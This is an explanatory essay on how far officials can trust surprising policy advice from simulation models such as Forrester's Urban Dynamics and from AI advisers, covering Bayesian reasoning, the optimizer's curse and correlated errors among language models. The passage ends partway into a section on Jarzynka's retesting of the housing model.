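# Trusting counterintuitive policy advice from complex models and AI advisers

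## How a simulation model comes to give surprising advice

Governments often use computer models to estimate what a policy would do before they adopt it. A simulation model is a set of equations that a computer solves period by period, so that the state of a city or an economy at the end of one year is the starting point for the next. Sometimes the result contradicts what nearly everyone expected. Advice based on such a result is counterintuitive, because the people who must decide would otherwise have judged it wrong or harmful, and they usually cannot check it themselves. The best-known disputes of this kind began around 1970 with Jay Forrester, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose models led him to recommend that American cities cut low-cost housing and that the world restrain economic growth. AI systems now produce policy advice too. Some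 learn tax rules in simulated economies, while language models, which are trained on text, answer officials' questions. The people who receive this advice have much the same difficulty checking it.

### What the models consist of

Forrester began developing his method, system dynamics, at MIT in 1956. Its models contain two basic kinds of quantity, stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that accumulates, such as the homes in a town. A flow is the rate at which something adds to or reduces a stock, such as the number of homes builders finish each year. *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) compares stocks and flows to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit-and-loss statement lists flows.

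Stocks and flows form feedback loops, chains of effects that return to their starting point. Someone filling a glass watches the water and closes the tap as it nears the rim, so the level controls the flow that raises it. This kind of loop counteracts change. Other loops amplify it, as when new shops draw customers to a street and the customers make further shops worth opening. Many loops contain delays. A city that approves a housing estate this year may wait three years for the homes. A policy can therefore seem successful until the slower loops take effect.

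When a relationship has no known formula, the modeller draws a curve, called a table function. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, used one to link pollution to deaths in a model of the world. The curve doubled the death rate when pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and multiplied it by ten at 60 times that level. Nobody had observed global pollution at either level, so the numbers were a judgement.

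Changing a single curve in a model can change its outcome. MIT's *Guided Study Program in System Dynamics* (1999) gives students a model in which a population outgrows its resource and collapses, and asks them to find one table function that could be altered to produce smooth levelling-off, or even endless growth. In MIT's solutions, it is the curve that links the remaining resource to the rate of loss. The course calls the altered behaviour unrealistic, but the software runs the altered model just as it runs the original. This is a small case of sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs or structure to see whether its conclusions change. Exogenous inputs are obvious ones to change. These are values that the modeller supplies from outside the model, such as the world oil price in a model of a town's budget.

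### A town with too few jobs

An invented town has 10,000 workers, 9,000 jobs and 10,000 homes, one for each worker, so unemployment is 10 per cent and no home is empty. The number of jobs is set outside the model and stays fixed. People compare towns by a score, the number of empty homes minus the number of unemployed workers. This town and comparable towns all score −1,000, so nobody has a reason to move. When the scores differ, the number of newcomers to the higher-scoring town each year equals a quarter of the gap.

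The council now builds 1,600 homes. The town's score rises to 1,600 − 1,000 = 600, which is 1,600 above the other towns' scores, so 400 workers arrive in the first year. They fill 400 of the homes and add 400 to the unemployed. The score falls to 1,200 − 1,400 = −200 and the gap shrinks to 800, so 200 more workers arrive in the second year.

| | Workers | Empty homes | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Score |
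|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% | −1,000 |
| Homes completed | 10,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 600 |
| After year 1 | 10,400 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 13.5% | −200 |
| After year 2 | 10,600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 15.1% | −600 |
| After year 3 | 10,700 | 900 | 1,700 | 15.9% | −800 |
| After year 4 | 10,750 | 850 | 1,750 | 16.3% | −900 |
| Where it settles | 10,800 | 800 | 1,800 | 16.7% | −1,000 |

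Migration stops when the town is again exactly as attractive as everywhere else. By then 800 homes stand empty and 1,800 people have no work.

If newcomers instead look only at unemployment, the new homes leave the score at −1,000, nobody moves in, and unemployment stays at 10 per cent, so the result disappears. Between these extremes, the size of the effect depends on how much weight people give to housing. Unemployment settles at 14.6 per cent if an empty home counts half as much as an unemployed worker, and at 11.3 per cent if it counts a tenth as much.

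The conclusion depends even more on the assumption that the number of jobs is fixed. If each newcomer brought one extra job to the town, say by spending money in local shops, all 1,600 homes would fill and the unemployment rate would fall to 8.6 per cent. A mayor who is told only that new homes raise unemployment would not know about either assumption.

Switching assumptions off in this way also works on real policy models. In *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson added jobs to a simulated town. The new jobs lowered unemployment when they switched off the two feedback loops linking employment to migration and to business construction. With the loops on, people moved in, firms built less, and the gain disappeared.

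Their other example is a welfare model from a project with New York State agencies and three county governments, begun in 1997 after a federal reform of benefits. In the model, families move from benefits into insecure jobs, and from there either into secure employment or back onto benefits. Adding 20 per cent to the capacity for getting families into a first job increased the number on benefits. More families reached the services that support people in new jobs than those services could handle, so more of them fell back. Adding 20 per cent to the later services instead reduced the number. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues held the probability of falling back constant, more help getting into a first job reduced the number on benefits, as officials expected. The surprising result therefore depended on one curve, which the modellers had based on meetings with experts. An agency could at least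 compare that curve with its own case records, but no one had records of pollution at 60 times the 1970 level.

### Forrester's general argument

Forrester thought such reversals were typical of social systems. In his 1971 paper, which grew out of testimony he gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in October 1970, he started from the premise that everyone who makes a decision already relies on a mental model, so the only choice is which model to use. He reported that managers in troubled companies generally described their own aims, pressures and actions correctly. When he combined the policies they described in a computer model, those policies were in many instances enough to produce the trouble. The managers were making things worse by intensifying their own remedy. On this view, people fail to foresee the reversals because, although they judge the parts of a system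 fairly well, they go wrong in working out what the parts do together, which a computer does reliably.

Later experiments support the claim about consequences. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most left (95 per cent). Only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when departures begin to exceed arrivals, but 29 per cent chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. Most of these students had technical degrees, and all had taken calculus. The task had only one stock, two flows and no feedback, so unaided intuition is unlikely to do better on a city.

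The claim about the parts is harder to accept. Reading two lines off a graph is easy, but a model of a city or the world needs curves for conditions nobody has lived through, and the computer calculates the consequences of a curve whether the curve is good or bad. Forrester accepted that a model is "only as good as the expertise which lies behind its formulation", but he held that the information people already act on is generally sufficient.

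From his work on companies and cities he drew three claims about social systems:

- Most policies have little effect, because the system compensates for them. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues give the example of a police campaign that cuts the supply of drugs, which raises prices and so attracts new dealers.
- A few points in the system are sensitive, but they are not where people look, and someone who does find one will probably push it the wrong way. Forrester's examples were low-cost housing and the rate of investment, both of which he wanted to reduce.
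- Short-run gains often bring long-run losses. By the short run he meant five to ten years, and by the long run anything beyond ten.

Advice is hard to test when the recommended policy makes things worse before it makes them better. If a good policy makes things worse for its first decade, people can't tell from the early results whether it is good or bad.

In his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman objected to this whole pattern of reasoning and placed Forrester in a long line of writers who argued that attempts to improve society achieve the opposite of their aim. Hirschman accepted that this sometimes happens but doubted that it happens nearly as often as such writers suppose. Side effects usually reduce a benefit without eliminating it. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but total deaths are unlikely to rise. Some programmes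 barely change behaviour at all. People do not blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit, for example. Governments also mostly proceed in small, repeated steps, which gives them a good chance of noticing a policy that backfires.

Forrester would presumably answer that last point by citing delays, since the time between a cause and its effect is longer than most officials stay in post. Neither man counted cases, so they leave open how often true reversals happen. Hirschman's definition is still useful because it requires a policy to harm the very thing it was meant to improve. The welfare model meets that test, but the invented town does not, because its council set out to provide homes and 800 more workers have one.

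### Three reasons why advice surprises

A recommendation can surprise its audience because it rests on an unexpected consequence, serves an unusual objective, or results from an error.

Forrester's clearest example of an unexpected consequence is a job-training programme he added to his urban model. The programme moved unskilled people straight into skilled work at no cost, yet unemployment in the model rose. It took him a day to find out why. Firms had stopped doing their own training, which offset about half of the programme. Not all the extra skilled workers could find jobs, and many returned to the unskilled group. The programme's publicity also drew unemployed people from other cities. Everyone involved wanted lower unemployment, and a sceptic can question the strength of each mechanism separately. Forrester took some comfort from a Boston adviser who recalled that Detroit had both the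 country's best training programme and its fastest-rising unemployment. That is weak support, since Detroit's unemployment could have had many other causes.

Advice that serves an unusual objective can be surprising even when nobody disputes the forecast. In a 1995 revision of his paper, Forrester suggested that the United States consider confining its cities so that housing and industry could not spread onto any more farmland or forest. He expected this to make city life harder, and he intended that pressure to end population growth sooner. A mayor would find the proposal perverse because a mayor's job is to make the city better for the people in it, while Forrester was ranking policies by the long-run welfare of the whole country. In the invented town, two people who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about the 1,600 homes, because someone who ranks policies by the unemployment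 rate should oppose building them and someone who ranks policies by the number of people housed should support it.

Errors are the least interesting source of surprise and possibly the hardest to spot. Some are obvious. Forrester notes that early runs of a model may be absurd, with negative inventories or a negative number of students in a school. Other errors can take several simulated years to show. Suppose the programmer of the invented town typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that unemployed workers attract newcomers. The first year is unchanged, with unemployment at 13.5 per cent. After four years it has reached 22.4 per cent, and the advice against building looks stronger than ever. The number of empty homes falls below zero only in the fifth year, so a run that stopped at year four would contain nothing impossible. Software can also add assumptions that nobody chose. When a value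 runs off the end of a table function, Vensim, a program for building these models, keeps using the last number on the curve. It displays a warning to the person running the model, but an official who later reads the summary has no way of knowing about it.

That official typically gets a recommendation, a chart and a few paragraphs of explanation, which look much the same in all three cases. The explanation is of limited help because people can find plausible stories for mistaken results as well as correct ones. Forrester accepted the job-training result only after he had found a story that made it plausible. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real pattern. When a student's model of diabetes produced a pattern absent from the medical literature, diabetes researchers told the student that they had once seen it in a patient but had always attributed the readings to measurement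 error.

Telling the three apart requires asking what the modeller was trying to maximise, reading the equations, and rerunning the model with the doubtful loops switched off. Forrester wanted people to do this, and he regarded explicit assumptions as a chief advantage of computer models over mental ones. But his general argument also implies that sound advice will seem wrong to officials, which gives them a reason to distrust their own objections. Hirschman complained of this as "intellectual terrorism", a phrase he borrowed from French, because Forrester tells readers at the outset that they have little chance of understanding how society works. Officials who accept that stop relying on their own objections, which are their most readily available means of noticing a mistake.

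## How much surprise should count against an adviser

Officials who accept all surprising advice will accept errors along with insights, but they will learn nothing from an adviser if they reject whatever sounds wrong. The weight an objection deserves depends on how plausible the policy seemed before the adviser recommended it and how often the adviser is wrong. Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two.

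### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose an official and an adviser mean the same thing by "good", and the adviser endorses 80 per cent of good policies and 10 per cent of bad ones. Take 1,000 policies that the official thinks each have an even chance of being good. About 500 are good and 500 are bad, so the adviser endorses about 400 good policies and 50 bad ones. An endorsement therefore raises the probability that a policy is good from 50 per cent to 400/450, or about 89 per cent.

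If the adviser instead assesses 1,000 policies that strike the official as probably harmful, each with a 5 per cent chance of being good, only 50 are good. The adviser endorses 40 of those and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so about 30 per cent of the 135 policies it endorses are good. The adviser is as accurate as before, but most of its endorsements are now mistakes because many more of the policies it assesses are bad.

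The general formula is Bayes' rule. The probability that a policy is both good and endorsed equals P(good) × P(endorsed given good). It also equals P(endorsed) × P(good given endorsed). Setting the two equal and dividing gives:

P(good given endorsed) = P(good) × P(endorsed given good) ÷ P(endorsed)

The arithmetic is easier in odds. This adviser endorses good policies eight times as often as bad ones, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that a policy is good by eight. If a policy has a 5 per cent chance of being good, its odds are 1 to 19, and an endorsement raises them to 8 to 19. For an endorsement to raise them to even, an adviser who endorses 80 per cent of good policies could endorse only about 4 per cent of bad ones.

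A rise from 5 to 30 per cent is still large. It might well justify a cheap trial that the government could reverse, though probably not demolishing a neighbourhood. The 30 per cent figure holds only if the adviser makes no more mistakes on strange policies than on ordinary ones. If it endorses 20 per cent of bad policies when they are unlike any it has been tested on, the figure falls to 17 per cent.

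### What surprising advice does to trust

So far the official has known how accurate the adviser is. Usually the official is unsure, and then surprising advice is also evidence that the adviser is unreliable. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be reliable or useless. A reliable adviser endorses 80 per cent of good policies and 5 per cent of bad ones, while a useless one endorses half of all policies at random.

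The adviser endorses a policy that previously had a 5 per cent chance of being good. A reliable adviser would endorse such a policy with probability 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, and a useless one with probability 0.5. The chance that the adviser is reliable therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.0875 ÷ 0.5875, or about 15 per cent. The chance that the policy is good rises only to 11 per cent, whereas an endorsement from an adviser known to be reliable would have raised it to 46 per cent.

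| Chance that the policy is good, before | Chance that the policy is good, after | Chance that the adviser is reliable, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 70% | 46% |
| 95% | 98% | 60% |

The 11 per cent already includes the loss of trust in the adviser, so an official who marks the policy down again because they distrust its source counts the same surprise twice. But the loss of trust also carries over to the adviser's next recommendation. An endorsement that would have raised confidence in a policy from 50 to 70 per cent before the surprise now raises it to only 56 per cent.

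In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave volunteers short claims from invented sources, such as a clinical nurse specialist who recommends valium for a severe cough. Volunteers lowered their opinion of sources that made unexpected claims and raised it for those that made expected ones. The paper also describes a model in which a source can be so unreliable that its claims are reasons to believe the opposite. Simulated groups whose members reason like this tend to split into opposed camps. An official who regards a modeller as a political opponent may reason the same way, in which case the modeller's endorsement will not help a policy.

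How far trust should fall depends on how often a useless adviser would endorse a policy. If a useless adviser endorsed only 10 per cent of policies, chosen at random, the same surprising endorsement would leave a 47 per cent chance that the adviser being judged is reliable, hardly lower than before. An odd recommendation should therefore reduce trust less when the adviser seldom recommends anything.

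An adviser who loses credibility by giving surprising advice can regain it if the advice works. The chance that the adviser is reliable rises to 62 per cent if the government tries the 5 per cent policy and it works, and drops to 9 per cent if it fails. But regaining credibility takes longest with policies that Forrester expected to do harm for years before they do good.

### When the official's own judgement is poor

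The 5 per cent in these examples is the official's estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose that 30 per cent of the policies that officials give a 5 per cent chance of turning out well actually do. An official who knew this should start from 30 per cent, and an endorsement from the first adviser, whose rates are 80 and 10 per cent, would then raise the probability to 77 per cent. Forrester's claim that intuition fails in social systems implies that officials' estimates need this kind of correction. Nobody has measured how large the correction should be for real policies, but experimenters have measured how people handle delay and accumulation in much simpler settings.

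The best-known of these experiments uses the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from the next player down the chain and orders beer from the next player up, and the beer takes weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week and owing a case costs a dollar. Players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

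In the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989), Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and analysed the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players in these games were students and business executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman ran on a computer with the same limited information. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The discarded games tended to be slightly more erratic, so the full group probably did worse.

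Sterman fitted an equation to each player's orders and found that players, on average, allowed for only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. One factory player ignored this beer, ordered as many as 50 cases a week to clear a backlog, and later had 69 cases in stock. A consultant who had told that player to cut orders in the middle of a shortage would have been right, even though the advice would have sounded foolish. Another factory player allowed for the beer on the way, cut orders before the backlog peaked, and steadied the whole chain.

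After each game, the players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases followed by a steep fall, and blamed the customers for their losses. Some expressed strong disbelief when they saw the real figures. This is probably the most useful finding for judging an official's estimate, because the players had made the mistake themselves and had just watched its effects, yet still blamed something outside the system.

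In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain, so a lack of information about demand doesn't fully explain the problem. Practice helps more. Players' results improved significantly when Fu and Gonzalez had them play repeatedly, but a city can't get that kind of practice with its housing policy.

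People have trouble with accumulation even without feedback or delay. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount in the tub. The patterns were simple, but Cronin and colleagues report that fewer than half of the students got it right.

After most students failed to say when the store was fullest in the department-store task described earlier, Cronin and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the errors. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 and presented them as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or plain text. Performance on the simplified line graph was not significantly better than on the original. Replacing the store with a bathtub or two moving cars made no significant difference either. They also told 32 undergraduates that they could leave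 as soon as all their answers were correct, instead of staying for an hour. Only 16 per cent identified the fullest minute at the first attempt. When the experimenters marked the wrong answers and handed the papers back, the share who had found the correct answer rose to 28 per cent at the second attempt and 81 per cent by the seventh, and then stopped rising.

In the last experiment, 282 students drew their own graphs of the number of people in the store. Of the wrong graphs, 71 per cent copied the shape of either the inflow or the inflow minus the outflow. People who reason like this about climate conclude that greenhouse gases in the air will level off once emissions stop growing. But when the paper appeared, emissions were about double what natural processes removed, so the amount in the air would have kept rising even if emissions had fallen somewhat.

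These results give officials good reason to doubt an estimate that depends on working out a delay or an accumulation in their heads, but they don't show that any particular model does better. The computer beat the people playing the beer game because Sterman knew the game's rules exactly, and anyone can check the answer to the store problem by adding and subtracting. A model of a city may have neither advantage. Sterman remarks that consultants and models share many of the limitations of the managers they advise.

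The experiments suggest that an official who accepts every curve in the model and objects only to the result is probably wrong. They don't show who is right when the official disputes a curve, such as how many people move to a town for its empty homes. An official who distrusts both the model and her own estimate has reason to move from 5 per cent towards "I don't know", which is still far from accepting the model's answer.

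### The best of many options

When a computer scores thousands of policies and reports the one with the highest score, that score is usually too high, even if the scoring is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose three policies all have a true value of zero, and a model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The top policy will be the one with the most favourable error, and the highest of three such errors averages about 0.85, so a government that takes the top score at face value will, on average, expect a benefit of about 0.85 and get none.

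The gap grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 standard errors with 10 equal options to 2.0 with 30 and 3.2 with 1,000. It shrinks when one option really is better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. The winner's score is still too high by 0.54 on average when the true values are one unit apart, and by 0.21 when they are two units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler trace the difference to an error in their simulation, which someone outside the team had pointed out. The wrong figures also fell as the options moved apart, so their pattern did not look odd.

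The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that choosing the top option need not be a bad decision, but believing its score is a mistake. That mistake matters a good deal when the alternative is to do nothing, since a government may accept real disruption for a benefit that exists only in the estimate.

The curse affects unfamiliar policies most, because their scores contain the largest errors. Suppose twenty policies are all worthless, and the standard error is 1 for the ten familiar ones and 3 for the ten unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar policy will get the top score about 96 per cent of the time. A wide search therefore tends to produce surprising advice even when the unfamiliar policies are no better than the familiar ones, and an official who hears only about the winner can't tell how many policies it beat.

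Smith and Winkler's remedy is again Bayesian. It pulls each score towards the value expected of such policies beforehand, and pulls harder when the score is less certain. Suppose the true values of policies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A score with a standard error of 1 should then be halved, and a score with a standard error of 3 should be divided by ten. An unfamiliar policy that scores 4.5 with the larger error drops to 0.45, below a familiar policy that scores 1.5 with the smaller error and drops to 0.75. The standard error is hard to estimate, because rerunning a model with different random numbers does not reveal the error that comes from a wrong curve or a missing feedback loop.

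### Several advisers who agree

An official who doubts one adviser will naturally ask another. If each adviser endorses 80 per cent of good policies and 10 per cent of bad ones, one endorsement raises the chance that a policy is good from 5 to 30 per cent. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, a second endorsement raises it to 77 per cent and a third to 96 per cent. If the second adviser only repeats the first, the chance stays at 30 per cent. If the second repeats the first half the time and judges independently the other half, two endorsements bring it to 41 per cent.

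Advisers can make the same mistakes without copying one another. In the invented town, if many consultants built their own models but made the same assumptions about jobs and migration, they would all warn against the new homes. The council could conclude from their agreement that the arithmetic was right, but not whether newcomers bring jobs.

Language models share some mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by asking models to judge which of two answers was better and comparing their errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as those of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. The study made ten judges by running five small models with two kinds of instruction each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.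 At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

Better models still made correlated errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

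Other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to estimate unfamiliar quantities tend to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, so averaging their answers cannot remove the error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but an official without the answer key could not have known which one.

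Choosing advisers for their differences helps only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than the larger group's, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5. All these measurements depended on questions with known answers. An untried policy has no known answer, so the official has to find out directly which assumptions, data and objectives the advisers share.

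## Urban Dynamics and the advice to cut low-cost housing

Forrester's advice on housing came from *Urban Dynamics*, his 1969 book about a simulated American city. He had not worked on cities before 1968. That year John Collins, who had just finished his second term as mayor of Boston, became a visiting professor at MIT. Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, attributes their collaboration to chance. Collins had had polio and needed an office in a building with disabled access. Forrester's building had it, and the office next to his was empty.

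As mayor, Collins had run a rebuilding programme, and nearly half of Boston's population lived in the areas he marked for renewal. Forrester drew on the experience of Collins and of property developers and businessmen who had worked with him. According to Wood, Forrester used no data to build the model and relied on Collins to confirm that it was accurate. That was a weak check, because the group all regarded economic growth as a city's main purpose and thought federal anti-poverty programmes got in its way.

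### The simulated city

The model has nine stocks, three each for businesses, housing and people.

| | Newest or richest | Middle | Oldest or poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | New enterprises | Mature businesses | Declining industry |
| Housing | Premium | Worker | Low-cost |
| People | Managers and professionals | Skilled workers | Underemployed |

The underemployed are people who have no job or only unskilled work. The city's area is fixed. When land is available, builders put up new businesses if the city has enough workers, and premium and worker housing if people want homes. As businesses age, they offer fewer and worse-paid jobs at each stage. Homes age too, so the poorest group lives in housing that better-off people have left.

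A run of the model begins with mostly empty land and lasts 250 years. Businesses, homes and population grow together until the land is nearly full. Construction then slows while existing businesses and homes continue to age, so jobs disappear and low-cost housing accumulates. Stagnation sets in around year 150. By year 250 the city has settled into a state with too few jobs for the underemployed and more low-cost homes than they need. Forrester tested each policy on this stagnant city, usually for another 50 years.

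### Why new homes make the city worse

One of the programmes Forrester tested builds enough low-cost homes each year for 5 per cent of the underemployed. Unemployment rises in the model even though the city pays nothing, as if the federal government met the whole cost.

The damage begins with migration. The model calculates how many underemployed people arrive each year by multiplying a normal rate by several factors:

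arrivals = normal rate × housing × jobs × chance of moving up × public spending × housing programmes

A factor above 1 attracts people and a factor below 1 deters them. If new homes raise the housing factor by 20 per cent, arrivals return to their old rate only when the product of the other factors has fallen to about 83 per cent of its old value (1 ÷ 1.2). Much of that fall comes from the jobs factor, because unemployment rises as people arrive.

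Forrester's city works like the invented town, except that the housing programme also reduces the number of jobs, which was fixed in the town. New homes take land that businesses could have used, while existing businesses keep ageing. Skilled workers find the city less attractive when there are fewer than two of them for each underemployed person, and when they stay away, firms build less. The programme also builds more homes as the number of underemployed people grows, because it provides homes for 5 per cent of them.

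Forrester attributed the crowding of families into small flats to low income, although a mayor who saw it would naturally conclude that the city needed more housing. In his account, poor families share flats because they cannot afford separate ones, while landlords who collect too little rent abandon other buildings nearby. He argued that building more homes brings in more people who also lack income. The argument is plausible for a city with many abandoned buildings, but much less so for one where every habitable flat is full.

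Forrester tested three other programmes. One created jobs for the underemployed, either by busing them to work in the suburbs or by having the government employ them. Another trained them for skilled work, with the disappointing results described earlier. The third gave the city federal money. He judged all four programmes, including low-cost housing, to be somewhere between neutral and highly harmful. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) attributed the poor results of both federal aid and low-cost housing to their attracting more of the underemployed. Low-cost housing also uses up land.

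### Demolition as a cure

Forrester's remedy was to demolish ageing low-cost housing and give the land to businesses. New firms bring jobs, which would normally attract more underemployed people. But with fewer homes available, fewer come, and those already in the city have a better chance of finding work. As the balance shifts towards skilled workers, more skilled workers and managers want to move in, and firms build more. Forrester called the reduction in housing "absolutely essential", because newcomers would otherwise fill the additional jobs.

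Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, reran this policy for a master's degree at the University at Albany. With 5 per cent of low-cost homes demolished each year, the original model behaved much as Forrester had reported. The underemployed population shrank, unemployment among them fell, and more of them moved up into skilled work. They also lived in more crowded homes, and more skilled workers dropped into underemployment.

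Unemployment can fall because people found jobs or because they left. Suppose, for example, that the invented town's council demolishes 1,000 of the original 10,000 homes, and that each household that has to share counts as minus one empty home in the town's score. People leave until the town is again as attractive as its neighbours.

| | Workers | Jobs | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Households sharing |
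|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demolition | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Land stays empty | 9,500 | 9,000 | 500 | 5.3% | 500 |
| Firms on the land create 500 jobs | 9,750 | 9,500 | 250 | 2.6% | 750 |

If the land stays empty, unemployment nearly halves because the town has 500 fewer workers, although nobody has found a job. Of the remaining households, 500 have no home of their own. If firms use the land, 500 more people have work, which is a real gain, but more households have to share homes.

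New York may be closer to the case in which the land stays empty. *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) adapted Forrester's model to the city's housing market. Rider built the new model for the research organisation RAND, using local figures on housing, rents, running costs and profits. In the model, restricting construction and demolishing more slums drove poor people out of the city, as Forrester had found. But it had little effect on the number of jobs available, people's chances of moving up, or the arrival of skilled workers, the benefits that would have justified driving poor people out. Rider's model concentrated on housing and may have represented businesses less fully than Forrester's did.

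### Supporters and critics

In February 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, wrote to Forrester that he was reading *Urban Dynamics* "with the utmost interest", and invited him to Washington. Wood suspects that Moynihan cared more about the conclusions than about how Forrester had reached them, because the administration wanted reasons to cut its predecessor's social programmes. That may be right, but Moynihan also repeated Forrester's general argument, saying in a speech that October that common sense could be badly misleading about cities. The federal government later paid for a test of the model in Lowell, Massachusetts.

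William Patterson, a management consultant, reviewed the book for libertarian readers in *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, published in Reason. He noted that liberals condemned the book for questioning programmes they valued, and that some libertarians championed it because it agreed with what they already thought. He warned the libertarians that they could not defend the results without understanding the assumptions. Forrester had called the book "more an opening of a subject" than a set of final recommendations, but Patterson pointed out that Forrester then made recommendations anyway and cited the model as his authority.

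Criticism came quickly. Harvey Garn and Robert Wilson wrote *A critical look at urban dynamics* (1970) for the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and the economist Jerome Rothenberg was still examining the model's problems in 1974. Critics mainly objected to Forrester's goals, the model's omission of suburbs and its lack of data.

#### The goals

The political scientist Ida Hoos complained that Forrester called policies desirable or undesirable without explaining how he had decided. In 1971 the physicist Leo Kadanoff argued that Forrester's recommendations followed from his goals for the city. When Kadanoff ranked policies by how attractive they made the city to each group of people, he reached different conclusions.

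Attractiveness is a reasonable measure of welfare in this model, because people move to the city when it offers them more than the place they are leaving. Forrester treated the arrival of poor people as the reason a housing programme fails, but their arrival is also a sign that the programme benefited them.

Forrester maintained that the four programmes failed even when judged only by their long-run effect on poor people. He also said that a city could revive without driving out its poor residents, because they would move up into better jobs. But he held that migration prevents life for any economic class from remaining much better or worse in one city than in the rest of the country. If so, neither demolishing housing nor building it can make the city a better place to be poor for long, and poor people make lasting gains only if more of them stop being poor. His defence of demolition therefore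 depends on upward mobility, which increased in his model but hardly changed in Rider's.

#### The suburbs

The city in Forrester's model sits in what he called a "limitless environment", which supplies and absorbs people without being affected. The model has no suburbs that compete with the city for firms or employ its residents. Forrester accepted that outside forces act on a city but thought he could still treat it as a separate system. But James Hester, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, studied how cities grow and decline as production, transport and communications change, and concluded that his results "invalidate the specific policy conclusions reached by Forrester".

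Forrester later blamed federal spending on roads and suburban mortgages for helping richer people leave cities. That is a sensible explanation of urban decline, but his model did not include suburbs.

The boundary also affects the advice on housing. Forrester assumed that the federal government would pay for low-cost homes, yet he tested what happens when one city builds them. If every town in the invented example built 1,600 homes, all their scores would rise together, nobody would have a reason to move, and unemployment would stay at 10 per cent. In Forrester's model the homes would still take land from businesses, but far fewer poor people would move in from elsewhere. The same applies to demolition, because one city can reduce its unemployment by sending people elsewhere, but cities cannot all do so at once.

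#### The data

Aaron Fleisher, a professor of urban planning at MIT, objected that the book cited no data for the relationships in the model, and called it "entirely groundless". According to Reason, Forrester replied that social scientists mostly measure separate quantities, while a system's behaviour depends on how its parts are connected. A slightly wrong number should therefore matter less than a missing connection.

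This argument has some merit, because in a model full of loops that counteract change, the other curves may partly cancel an error in one curve, just as they partly cancel the effect of a policy. But someone still has to establish that the connections exist and are strong enough to matter, and Patterson thought Forrester had not done so. He compared the model to a heated building with no thermostat setting that anyone can change. Every variable in the model responds to the others, so it resists interference, and that resistance may be a feature of the model and not of real cities. His comparison goes a little too far, since demolition changes the simulated city a great deal.

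Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, examined Forrester's answer by altering key numbers in his model, adding rent control and varying how many workers businesses need. They varied the labour requirements to explore how the model depends on inputs set outside it. This kind of test is important for a theory that blames decline on land and housing, because a city can also lose jobs if factories buy machines that replace half their workers, even when its land and homes stay the same.

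### Which assumptions carried the result

Jarzynka set out to challenge the model and openly disliked its conclusion. She supported building more public housing, where her grandmother had lived for 22 years. She changed the assumptions that looked most doubtful and retested the housing policies.

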